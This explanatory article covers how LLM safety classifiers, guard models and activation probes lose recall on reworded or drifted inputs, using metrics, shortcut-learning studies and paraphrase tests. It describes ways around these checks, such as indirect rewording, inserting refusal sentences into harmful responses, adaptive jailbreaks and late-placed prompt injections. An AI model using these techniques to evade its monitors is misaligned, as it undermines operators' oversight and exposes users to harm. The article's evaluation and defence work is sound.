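# Safety classifiers and evaluation proxies that lose recall on rephrased or drifted inputs

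## Safety classifiers, evaluation proxies and recall

A safety classifier is a model that scores a request or response for harm and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, use safety classifiers to catch requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks or self-harm, and to stop harmful answers before a user sees them. Researchers use similar models as judges, which label each answer in a test as harmful or harmless. The share of answers they label harmful goes into published safety figures.

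Developers check safety classifiers and evaluation proxies on a fixed set of examples. A classifier that does well on those examples can still miss the same harm when it is worded differently, comes from a new group of users, or arrives a year later. Its recall, the share of harmful items it catches, then falls. This loss is hard to see because nobody labels most of the traffic, and a missed item looks the same in the logs as a harmless one.

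### From input to flag

OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a free classifier for outside developers, which has the usual interface. The classifier takes text or an image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, a yes-or-no flag for each category, and one overall flag. In the worked example, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the classifier flags it for violence but not graphic violence.

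Classifiers differ in what they take as input. A guard model is a safety classifier built from a language model, and it works on text. According to *TWGuard* (2026), the first token (a word or word fragment) that a Llama Guard model produces is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that token serves as the score. Other guard models work from a written policy that the operator supplies at the time of use. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of such models, acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better, and that reasoning over a policy is too slow to apply to everything.

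An activation probe never receives the text. When a language model processes a prompt it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token, and the probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the simplest version, which they tested on requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe multiplies each token's activations x by learned weights w, averages the results over the prompt, adds a constant b and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

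score = σ(average of w·x + b), with a flag if score > τ

Here σ is the squeezing function and τ is the threshold. The monitored model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation, but each probe is specific to one model. OpenAI trains activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models, according to its system card for the GPT-5.6 models (2026), the document that describes their testing and safeguards.

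Operators often chain a classifier that uses little compute with one that uses more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cascade at Anthropic, in which a linear probe screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a fine-tuned language model. This saves a great deal of computation, but a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the cascade's recall can't exceed that of its first stage.

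The same model may serve as a guardrail or a judge. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), defines the two by their roles. A guardrail examines a prompt, a response or the model's internal features and returns "allow" or "block". A judge compares a finished response with a harmful goal and returns "true" or "false". A guardrail's error lets harm through or blocks an innocent user, while a judge's error changes the results reported in a paper.

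### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 (true positives) | 50 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 (false positives) | 989,010 (true negatives) | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

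All the basic measures come from this table:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 950 / 1,000, or 95%.
- The false negative rate is one minus recall: 50 / 1,000, or 5%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags: 9,990 / 999,000, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 950 / 10,940, or 8.7%.
- Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful: 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.1%.

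Recall uses only the harmful row and the false positive rate only the harmless row. Precision mixes the two, and so it depends on how common harm is. With prevalence p, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

On a test set that is 43.7% harmful, the same classifier would reach a precision of 98.7%. The 43.7% share comes from a test set in *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier. Another test set in the paper is entirely harmful, while only a few percent of real user traffic is. Precision measured on such sets does not carry over to real traffic.

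Ranking metrics also hide the problem. The most common is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which does not depend on prevalence. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. At a prevalence of 0.1%, with the threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, its precision is only 0.0040, or one correct alert in 250. Its false positive rate was 11.8% on ordinary benign runs and 38.7% on "hard negatives", harmless cases chosen because they resemble attacks. A single false positive rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which harmless items were used to measure it.

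Lowering the threshold catches more harm but can also block more harmless requests, as *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) points out for activation probes. *TRACE* (2026) notes that a guard can achieve high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content, so precision alone is not enough to choose a threshold. Many developers leave the threshold at 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found that two fine-tuned guard models scored best near 0.1 on a measure that balances precision and recall. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

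Another method is to fix the false positive rate. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This method is attractive because harmless text is plentiful, but it fixes only the false positive rate, so recall can still change.

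### A sixfold rise in misses

Now let recall in the example fall from 95% to 70%, with everything else unchanged.

| Recall | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | All flags | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 | 50 | 8.7% |
| 70% | 700 | 9,990 | 10,690 | 300 | 6.5% |

Misses rise sixfold, from 50 to 300, but the number of flags falls by only 250, or about 2%. An operator tracking that number would barely notice the drop, because more than 90% of flags are false positives. A rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.025% would add about 250 flags and cancel the drop.

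Reviewing every flag by hand would show that confirmed harmful requests had fallen from 950 to 700, but not why. Reviewers would also confirm about 700 if recall had stayed at 95% and the number of harmful requests had fallen to about 740. Telling the two cases apart requires labels for requests that the classifier did not flag, and after the drop in recall only about one in 3,300 of those is harmful.

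A loss of recall is harder to notice when the ratio of false flags to true ones is higher. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, the total would fall from about 1,450 flags to 1,200, or 17%, and an operator might well notice. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate that low on production traffic, but their rate includes both true and false flags in a narrow domain (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) where harmful requests are presumably much rarer than one in a thousand. If ten requests in a million were harmful, the same loss of recall would remove two or three flags out of roughly 500.

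### The flag as a proxy

An evaluation proxy is a measurement used in place of a property that is hard to observe, called its target. For example, a judge's verdict on whether an answer is harmful is a proxy for whether the answer would really help someone do harm, which would take an expert, and sometimes a laboratory, to establish. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts whose output counts as harmful. It is usually calculated from such verdicts, so the judge's errors affect it too.

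A deployed classifier is a proxy in the same sense, since its flag stands in for harm. The wording of a request is often not enough to tell whether harm would follow. *The Entanglement Wall* gives the example of malware, where similar language can describe deploying it or analysing it during an authorised incident response.

Karne argues that flagging a request adds no safety if the protected model would have refused it anyway, and therefore measures recall separately on the requests the model answered. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of indirectly worded harmful requests overall, but 26% of those the model refused and only 4% of those it answered. Recall over all harmful requests therefore overstated the protection the guard gave.

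For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports an overall recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, measured on an evaluation set that mixes difficult cases from production traffic, conversations from its investigations team and synthetic examples. Operators care about recall on live traffic, and whether it matches these figures depends on how closely the evaluation set resembles the harmful traffic they receive.

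### Covariate, label and concept shift

Recall can be written as an average over harmful inputs:

recall = Σ P(flag | x) · P(x | harmful)

The sum runs over all inputs x. The first factor describes the classifier, and the second describes the mix of harmful inputs it receives. If the classifier stays the same, recall can change only if that mix changes or people revise which inputs count as harmful. Three standard kinds of shift affect these quantities differently.

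In covariate shift, the inputs change while the correct label for any given input stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe on short prompts, then tested it on attacks placed inside very long prompts full of computer code. The surrounding code does not make an attack less harmful. The probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the long ones. Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the misses on long attacks to about 1%, at 22 times the training cost, which shows that the information needed to detect them was present. Covariate shift does not always lower recall. If only the harmless inputs change, the false positive rate changes instead.

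Label shift is a change in how common each class is, while the inputs within each class look the same as before. Suppose a service becomes popular with fraudsters, and harmful requests rise from one in a thousand to five in a thousand, but their wording doesn't change. Recall stays at 95% and the false positive rate at 1%. Precision rises from 8.7% to 32%, and misses rise from 50 to 250 per million requests because there are more harmful requests. Pure label shift therefore cannot explain a loss of recall, though someone who counts only incidents could easily mistake it for one.

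Under concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes, most often because a policy has changed. If a company prohibits a type of security research that it used to allow, a classifier trained on the old rules will pass requests that now count as harmful, and its recall falls even if users type the same things as before. Test sets become outdated in the same way. When OpenAI evaluated gpt-oss-safeguard on a moderation dataset from 2022, it had to adapt one of its policies to account for later changes.

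### Rewording, drift and adaptive attack

The same kind of shift can come about in quite different ways, and how it came about determines what a measured recall is worth.

Ordinary rewording can lower a classifier's recall even when nobody is trying to evade it and no time has passed. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, and two language models and two human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. At a fixed threshold, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. One likely reason is that the classifier relies on a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes an item harmful. Average recall is still meaningful for ordinary rewording if the test set contains the range of wordings that people use.

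Drift is any of the three shifts when it happens while a classifier is in use, as topics, users and products change over time. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), published in June, reports evaluations from September 2024 and states that they do not cover more recent datasets. The published scores therefore cannot show whether the classifier's recall has fallen since then.

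An adaptive attacker watches how the classifier responds and changes the input until one passes. This process selects for inputs the classifier misses, so average recall gives little protection. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, 45 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success, and an attacker who learns from each refusal could well do better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore measure robustness by the effort a successful attack takes. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against Anthropic's older system, and 2 in 226,000 against a replacement that checked each answer together with its prompt.

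The line between adaptive attacks and rewording is not always sharp. Kramár and colleagues call their test "adaptive red teaming", but a language model rewrote each attack only once and got no feedback. An earlier version with feedback had not done significantly better. Even so, their chosen probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, up from 9% of the original short ones.

The GPT-5.6 system card reports 80.6% recall in cybersecurity. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests, in every round of its cyber testing up to launch. The testers often needed only hours, but they could see the exact policy wording and the classifier's labels, which real attackers cannot.

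## How classifiers learn wording and source instead of harm

A classifier that misses a reworded harmful request has often learned to detect features that accompanied harm in its training data, such as a layout, a stock phrase or the habits of whoever compiled the dataset. Training reinforces any feature that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, and these features can separate them just as effectively as harm itself.

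### Why training favours whatever separates the classes

Logistic regression, the method behind many linear probes, shows the process in its simplest form. Each input has features, which here are either present (x = 1) or absent (x = 0). As in any linear probe, a weighted sum of the features gives the score, here a probability p that the input is harmful. Training then compares p with the label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and changes the weight of feature j in proportion to

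average of (y − p) · x_j

This expression does not take into account what a feature means. Suppose half the training examples are ordinary emails, all harmless, and half are jailbreak prompts, all harmful. Every email has a subject line and no jailbreak does. A second feature, "asks for something dangerous", occurs in 90% of the jailbreaks and 5% of the emails. All weights start at zero, so p starts at 0.5 for every example. The first change is −0.25 for the subject line and +0.21 for the dangerous request, so the subject line gets the weight with the larger magnitude. As the predictions improve, y − p shrinks towards zero and all the weights change more slowly, so the classifier never has to rely on the dangerous request alone. When a harmful request later arrives in an email, the subject line lowers its score.

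On new examples from the same two sources, this classifier would look excellent. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, state the general condition:

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent of x; z)

Here φ(x) is a surface feature of the input, z is the label, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the surface feature has higher mutual information with the label than the intent does, the classifier can minimise its training errors by using the surface feature.

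Li and colleagues tested language models fine-tuned to reject prompt injections, hostile instructions placed in a prompt or in material that an AI system reads, such as an email. In many training sets, the hostile instruction comes late in the prompt. The researchers put two harmless exam questions one after the other and changed nothing else. A Llama 3 model with one such defence refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while the undefended model refused 0.5% and 4%. These false refusals show what the model had learned, but they don't measure how many attacks it would miss.

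### Datasets with only one label

Developers often train detectors on a pool of public datasets, many of which contain only attacks or only harmless text. Any feature that identifies one of these single-label datasets also predicts the label.

Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) pooled 18 datasets covering direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. They contain about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. After Fomin merged two datasets that share the same task, six were wholly malicious, five were wholly benign and six had both labels. The single-label datasets hold 61% of the samples. Based on the published sample counts, a rule that used only a sample's source dataset, and always assigned that dataset's more common label, would be right about 90% of the time.

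The source is also easy to recognise. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a sample came from, using a language model's activations. It was right for 96.6% of samples, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. That classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. With the raw activations instead, accuracy was 89.1%.

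### Testing on a dataset the classifier has never seen

The usual test, five-fold cross-validation, splits the pooled data at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been tested on. Every source appears in both the training and the test data, so a classifier can score well by recognising sources. Leave-one-dataset-out testing withholds one dataset, trains on the others, tests on the withheld one and repeats this for each dataset.

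Fomin applied both tests to linear probes on four language models. AUC, also called AUROC, is the chance that a malicious sample scores higher than a benign one.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, held-out datasets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

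A fall from 0.996 to 0.912 sounds modest, but it means that the chance of ranking a pair the wrong way round rises from 0.4% to 8.8%, or 22-fold. The loss in recall is larger still at the low false positive rates that operators need. For the Llama probe, Fomin set thresholds that gave fixed false positive rates on the withheld benign datasets and measured recall on the withheld attacks:

| False positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in emails and documents | Injections through tools | Password extraction |
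|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 24.3% | 11.5% |
| 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 87.9% | 54.1% |
| 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 94.5% | 63.4% |

The AUC gives a rough estimate of the recall that cross-validation would predict. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) derives AUC = Φ(d/√2) for malicious and benign scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, where d is the distance between the curves in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Under this assumption, an AUC of 0.996 corresponds to about 97% recall at a false positive rate of 3%, and an AUC of 0.912 to about 51%. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, recall falls to about 86% and 23% respectively. Real scores rarely follow such curves exactly, but the estimates for 0.912 are fairly close to the measured values.

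Recall also varied widely between datasets. At the default threshold of 0.5, it was 98.9% on InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections delivered through tools, 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench, although AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. A probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. Developers could not have predicted these results from cross-validation, where all four models scored above 0.99.

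Some of the pooled gap may be an artefact, because the held-out AUC combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and those scores may not be comparable. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets. AUC calculated within a single withheld dataset avoids this problem, but it was still as low as 0.655 on BIPIA, a collection of injections in emails, tables and code. Single-label datasets don't explain the whole gap either, since accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of labels.

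### Which features depend on a single dataset

To find out which features a probe owed to particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out one dataset at a time. The retention of feature j is the smallest of these ratios:

r_j = min over i of w_j(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the weight with all the data and w_j(−i) the weight without dataset i. An invented case with three datasets shows how it works:

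| Feature | All data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play framing | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 |
| Chat-log layout | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15 |

The role-play feature keeps most of its weight when any one dataset is left out. Nearly all of the layout feature's weight comes from dataset C, and Fomin would count it as a shortcut because its retention is below 0.5. If leaving out a dataset reverses the sign of a feature's weight, its retention is negative, so it also counts as a shortcut.

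Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend on the cut-off. On the Llama model, 14% of features fell below 0.3 and 56% below 0.7. Checking only how often a feature fires on each class would have missed many of these shortcuts. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious samples as on benign ones, so they looked like sound evidence of an attack.

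A feature with low retention can still be relevant to harm, however. Six of the Llama shortcuts depended on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction attempts in the collection. A feature that detected these attempts would also lose its weight without Mosscap. Low retention shows that a feature depends on one dataset, but not whether it reflects a quirk of that dataset's layout or a real threat that the other datasets lack.

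Fomin then tried seven standard remedies. One trained the probe against an adversary that predicted which dataset each example came from, another removed the directions in activation space that best identified the dataset, and four changed how much each dataset, attack category or class counted in training. The last, tested on Gemma, deleted the shortcut features. The changes in held-out accuracy ranged from −1.75 to +0.7 points, far too little to close the gap.

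The worst result came from removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. Recall rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of email injections, but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Information about the source therefore seems to overlap with information about the attack inside the model, so deleting one damages the other.

### Probes that react to phrasing

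Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe learned to separate Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, from one of two sets of malicious questions. They then tested the probes on Dolly, a second set of harmless instructions, and on AdvBench and HarmBench, where accuracy equals recall because every item is malicious. The ranges below cover all seven models.

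| Malicious training set | Accuracy on the training sources | Recall on HarmBench | Recall on AdvBench | Dolly prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 12.4–20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 4.8–11.0% |

Six of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a smaller share of HarmBench prompts than of harmless Dolly prompts. If HarmBench was simply unlike a probe's training data, the probe should have flagged it about as often as other unfamiliar text. The lower rate suggests that some feature pushed the scores the wrong way. Phrasing is one plausible cause, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench items are commands, like the harmless instructions in Alpaca.

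To test the role of phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the originals still classified 63–92% of the harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to break the original pattern, that share dropped to between 0 and about 17%. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process.

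These experiments measure false alarms, so they show what the probes respond to but not how much recall is lost as a result. Another argument in the paper is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier using only counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. This shows that wording was enough to solve the task, but not that the probes used nothing else.

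Tsatsos tested whether probes learn more than vocabulary by training them on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the same alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. On types of prompt withheld from training, the probes reached an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. On OR-Bench, a collection by other authors, the probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier to 0.640. The probes had learned something beyond vocabulary, but much of their advantage was specific to XSTest.

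In the same study, Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. At that threshold, the four probes caught only 19%, 22%, 22% and 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Toxic prompts there scored lower overall, so a lower threshold would recover some of the loss but cause more false alarms. At their default threshold, the probes already flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts.

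### Refusal phrases that make harm look safe

Guard models that read text can learn shortcuts too. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets used to train guards that judge a language model's responses. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". This is probably because developers often collect harmless answers from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful ones from models without safety training.

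A response can contain a refusal and still give harmful help. Feng and colleagues inserted a short refusal sentence into harmful responses and left the rest of the text unchanged. They counted a failure if at least one of three such sentences switched the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they used three neutral sentences instead. The table shows the results for insertion at the start of a response, as percentages of all 282 harmful responses in the test set.

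| Guard | Recall, unchanged responses | Switched by a refusal | Switched by a neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
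| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard was trained on WildGuardMix, and the GuardReasoner models on GR-Train. WildGuard's recall would fall to about 30% if every response contained whichever of the three refusals made it miss the harm. The two Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis2 or a dataset derived from it. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 safe responses that redirect the user, explain the danger or offer other help, and a refusal affected these two guards hardly more than a neutral sentence did. The makers of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard have not publicly described their training data. For the 8B versions, the effect of a refusal exceeded that of the neutral sentence by only about two points.

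The order of the guards fits the theory that label imbalance causes the failure, but the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. A cleaner test would train the same model separately, once on balanced data and once on unbalanced data.

Feng and colleagues searched seven of the guards for the attention heads and neurons that carried the refusal effect and permanently switched them off. They disabled at most 8.6% of the components in any guard. The average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. Recall on unchanged responses rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, while F1, a measure that balances precision and recall, fell slightly from 75.3% to 75.0%. The guards could still recognise real refusals almost as well as before.

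### Testing the rival explanations

Recall may fall on a new dataset for several reasons, and shortcuts are only one of them. Each reason implies a different remedy, so experiments can tell them apart by testing the remedies.

| Explanation | What should restore recall |
|---|---|
| Shortcuts | Removing the feature, or breaking its link with the label in the training data |
| Missing coverage | Adding examples of the missing kind of harm |
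| Inconsistent labels | Labelling both datasets again under one policy |
| Limited capacity | A larger model or more flexible classifier trained on the same data |

Of the possible causes, limited capacity explains the least. When Wang and colleagues asked three of their language models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models correctly identified 96.5–99.8% of the items in AdvBench and HarmBench, so they had information that the probes failed to use. Larger models did not reliably help either. With BeaverTailsEval as the training set, recall on HarmBench was 29.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 13.0% for the 70-billion one. In Fomin's tests, a small neural network did worse on held-out datasets than the linear probe, with an AUC of 0.841 against 0.912. Capacity does seem to matter for the smallest models. Fomin's two smallest had the widest gaps, and in Feng and colleagues'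 study the smaller guard in each family had an average failure rate about six to seven percentage points higher than the larger one.

Inconsistent labels can't explain the refusal results, because each response is compared with itself before and after the insertion, and it remains harmful. They are also an unlikely cause of the collapse on AdvBench and HarmBench, where the language models' verdicts almost always agree with the labels. Their role in Fomin's collection is less clear. On the jayavibhav dataset, the probe's accuracy was 94.5% when it had trained on samples from the same source and 69.1% when it had not. Random labelling errors would have lowered both figures, but labels can be consistent within one dataset and still follow a different definition of "malicious" from the other datasets. Relabelling the pool under a single policy would show how much such differences contribute to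 the gap.

There is good evidence that missing training coverage contributes to the lower accuracy. When Fomin withheld both AdvBench and HarmBench, instead of one at a time, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on a similar dataset had helped considerably. For jailbreaks and for injections in external content, withholding the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one additional point, so training on other datasets of nominally the same type had evidently helped little.

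Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured this more directly for probes that detect replies harmful to a person. Three of the four test sets pair the same prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe can't infer the label from the prompt's topic. Probes trained on real samples of one kind and tested on the others reached a median AUC of only 0.75. About seven synthetic samples of the right kind produced half of the improvement that training could bring. A probe can therefore lose recall on a new kind of harm even when it can't use topic as a shortcut, and a few examples may recover much of that recall, as happened when Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to their training data. The paired design does not rule out shortcuts based on the style of the replies.

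The refusal study has the strongest evidence for shortcuts because it changes one feature, includes a control and reduces the failures by switching off specific components. But in Fomin's equivalent test, deleting all 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe only lowered its average AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features took over. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and held-out datasets. A mixture of shortcuts and missing coverage seems the most likely cause, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

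Changing the training data is more robust than deleting features afterwards, because relying on the shortcut no longer lowers the training loss. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard model trained on harmful and harmless examples that share the same sensitive vocabulary. For each area of harm, the harmless examples were generated to discuss real laws, cases or incidents from the viewpoint of a defender or scholar. This makes vocabulary a poor guide to the label, though a scholarly tone could become a new shortcut if harmful examples rarely have one.

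## What paraphrase does to a guard model's verdict

A paraphrase test rewords a whole response, whereas inserting a refusal changes one sentence. The test keeps the meaning and checks whether the guard's verdict stays the same. A paraphrase set is an item together with its rewordings, and the label flip rate is the share of sets in which at least one rewording changes the verdict.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, ran this test on six open guard models: two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. They reworded a language model's responses, not its users' requests. The guards could also read the user's prompt but were told to judge only the response. The results therefore don't show how often a user could get a request past a guard by rephrasing it.

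### One response through the test

The test has five steps:

1. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, responds to a prompt from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for detecting implicit hate speech.
2. The same model rewrites the response several times, with instructions to keep the meaning and tone.
3. The same model compares each rewording with the original and discards those that differ in meaning.
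4. The guard scores the original and the remaining rewordings. Here the score is the probability that a response is safe, so a low score means harm.
5. The researchers compare each score with a threshold of 0.5. If any rewording falls on the other side from the original, the set counts as flipped.

In one example, the guard scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98 and the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41, so it classified the second refusal as unsafe.

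Pinneri and Louizos also wrote a set of refusals by hand and scored each one after many different prompts. With Llama Guard 3 8B, every refusal averaged at least 0.95, but averages can hide rare reversals. For at least one prompt, the score for "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" differed from the original refusal's score by 0.99, almost the whole scale.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. To test how well Qwen judges meaning, Pinneri and Louizos used 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and counted a pair as equivalent if its average rating was 4 or more. Qwen's precision was 64%, so more than a third of the pairs it accepted averaged below 4. The precision of over 90% reported in the paper's main text requires either a looser definition of similarity or a filter so strict that it rejects more than 90% of the equivalent pairs.

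Precision was probably higher on the actual rewordings, because it rises with the share of pairs that are equivalent, and only about a quarter of the test pairs were. Qwen accepted 57% of the equivalent pairs and about 10% of the rest. If 80% of its rewordings kept the meaning, the same rates would give a precision of about 96%. Even then, a third of sets of ten accepted rewordings would contain at least one with a different meaning, and one changed verdict is enough for the whole set to count as flipped.

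### Half of a very small bin

Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original responses into three bins by score: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or more). The table shows the share of sets in each bin that flipped before any extra training.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
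| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

For Llama Guard 3 8B, rewording changed the verdict on half of the confidently unsafe responses and on one in 400 of the confidently safe ones. Some of this asymmetry would appear even if rewording only added random noise to the scores. When a guard rates nearly everything as safe, some of the few responses with very low scores are there because their exact wording happened to score badly, and a new wording will usually score closer to the rest. Qwen may also have toned down hateful language when rewording the responses.

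Pinneri and Louizos don't state how many responses each bin held, but each guard probably rated only a few dozen responses unsafe, meaning it scored them below 0.5. The flip rates they report for these responses all match simple fractions: 13/22 for Llama Guard 3 8B (59.09%), and 31/39, 29/43, 47/59, 7/11 and 19/32 for the other guards. Six arbitrary percentages would rarely all match fractions with denominators below 60.

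If Llama Guard 3 8B rated 22 responses unsafe, nine of them never flipped. Half of its confidently unsafe responses never flipped, so that bin held at most 18. Even if it held 18, nine flips would give a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 71%, so the 50% figure is very uncertain and the differences between guards in that column mean little.

### Why a flip rate is not a loss of recall

Suppose a guard flags a harmful response, and each rewording has an independent 5% chance of passing. With n rewordings, the chance that the set flips is

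1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Rewordings per set | Recall on a randomly chosen rewording | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 95% | 23% |
| 10 | 95% | 40% |
| 20 | 95% | 64% |

The flip rate rises with the number of rewordings in the set, even though the guard catches 95% of rewordings at every set size. Flip rates from studies that use different numbers of rewordings are therefore not comparable.

Real flips are not independent, because a response that scores near the threshold flips more easily than others. If 40% of sets of ten rewordings flip, the guard still catches 96% of all rewordings when one passes in each flipped set, but only 60% when all ten pass. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to report the share of individual rewordings that change the verdict.

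Flips can also raise recall, when a guard misses the original wording and catches the new one. If r is recall on the originals, a the share of caught items that rewording hides and b the share of missed items that it exposes, then

recall after rewording = r(1 − a) + (1 − r)b

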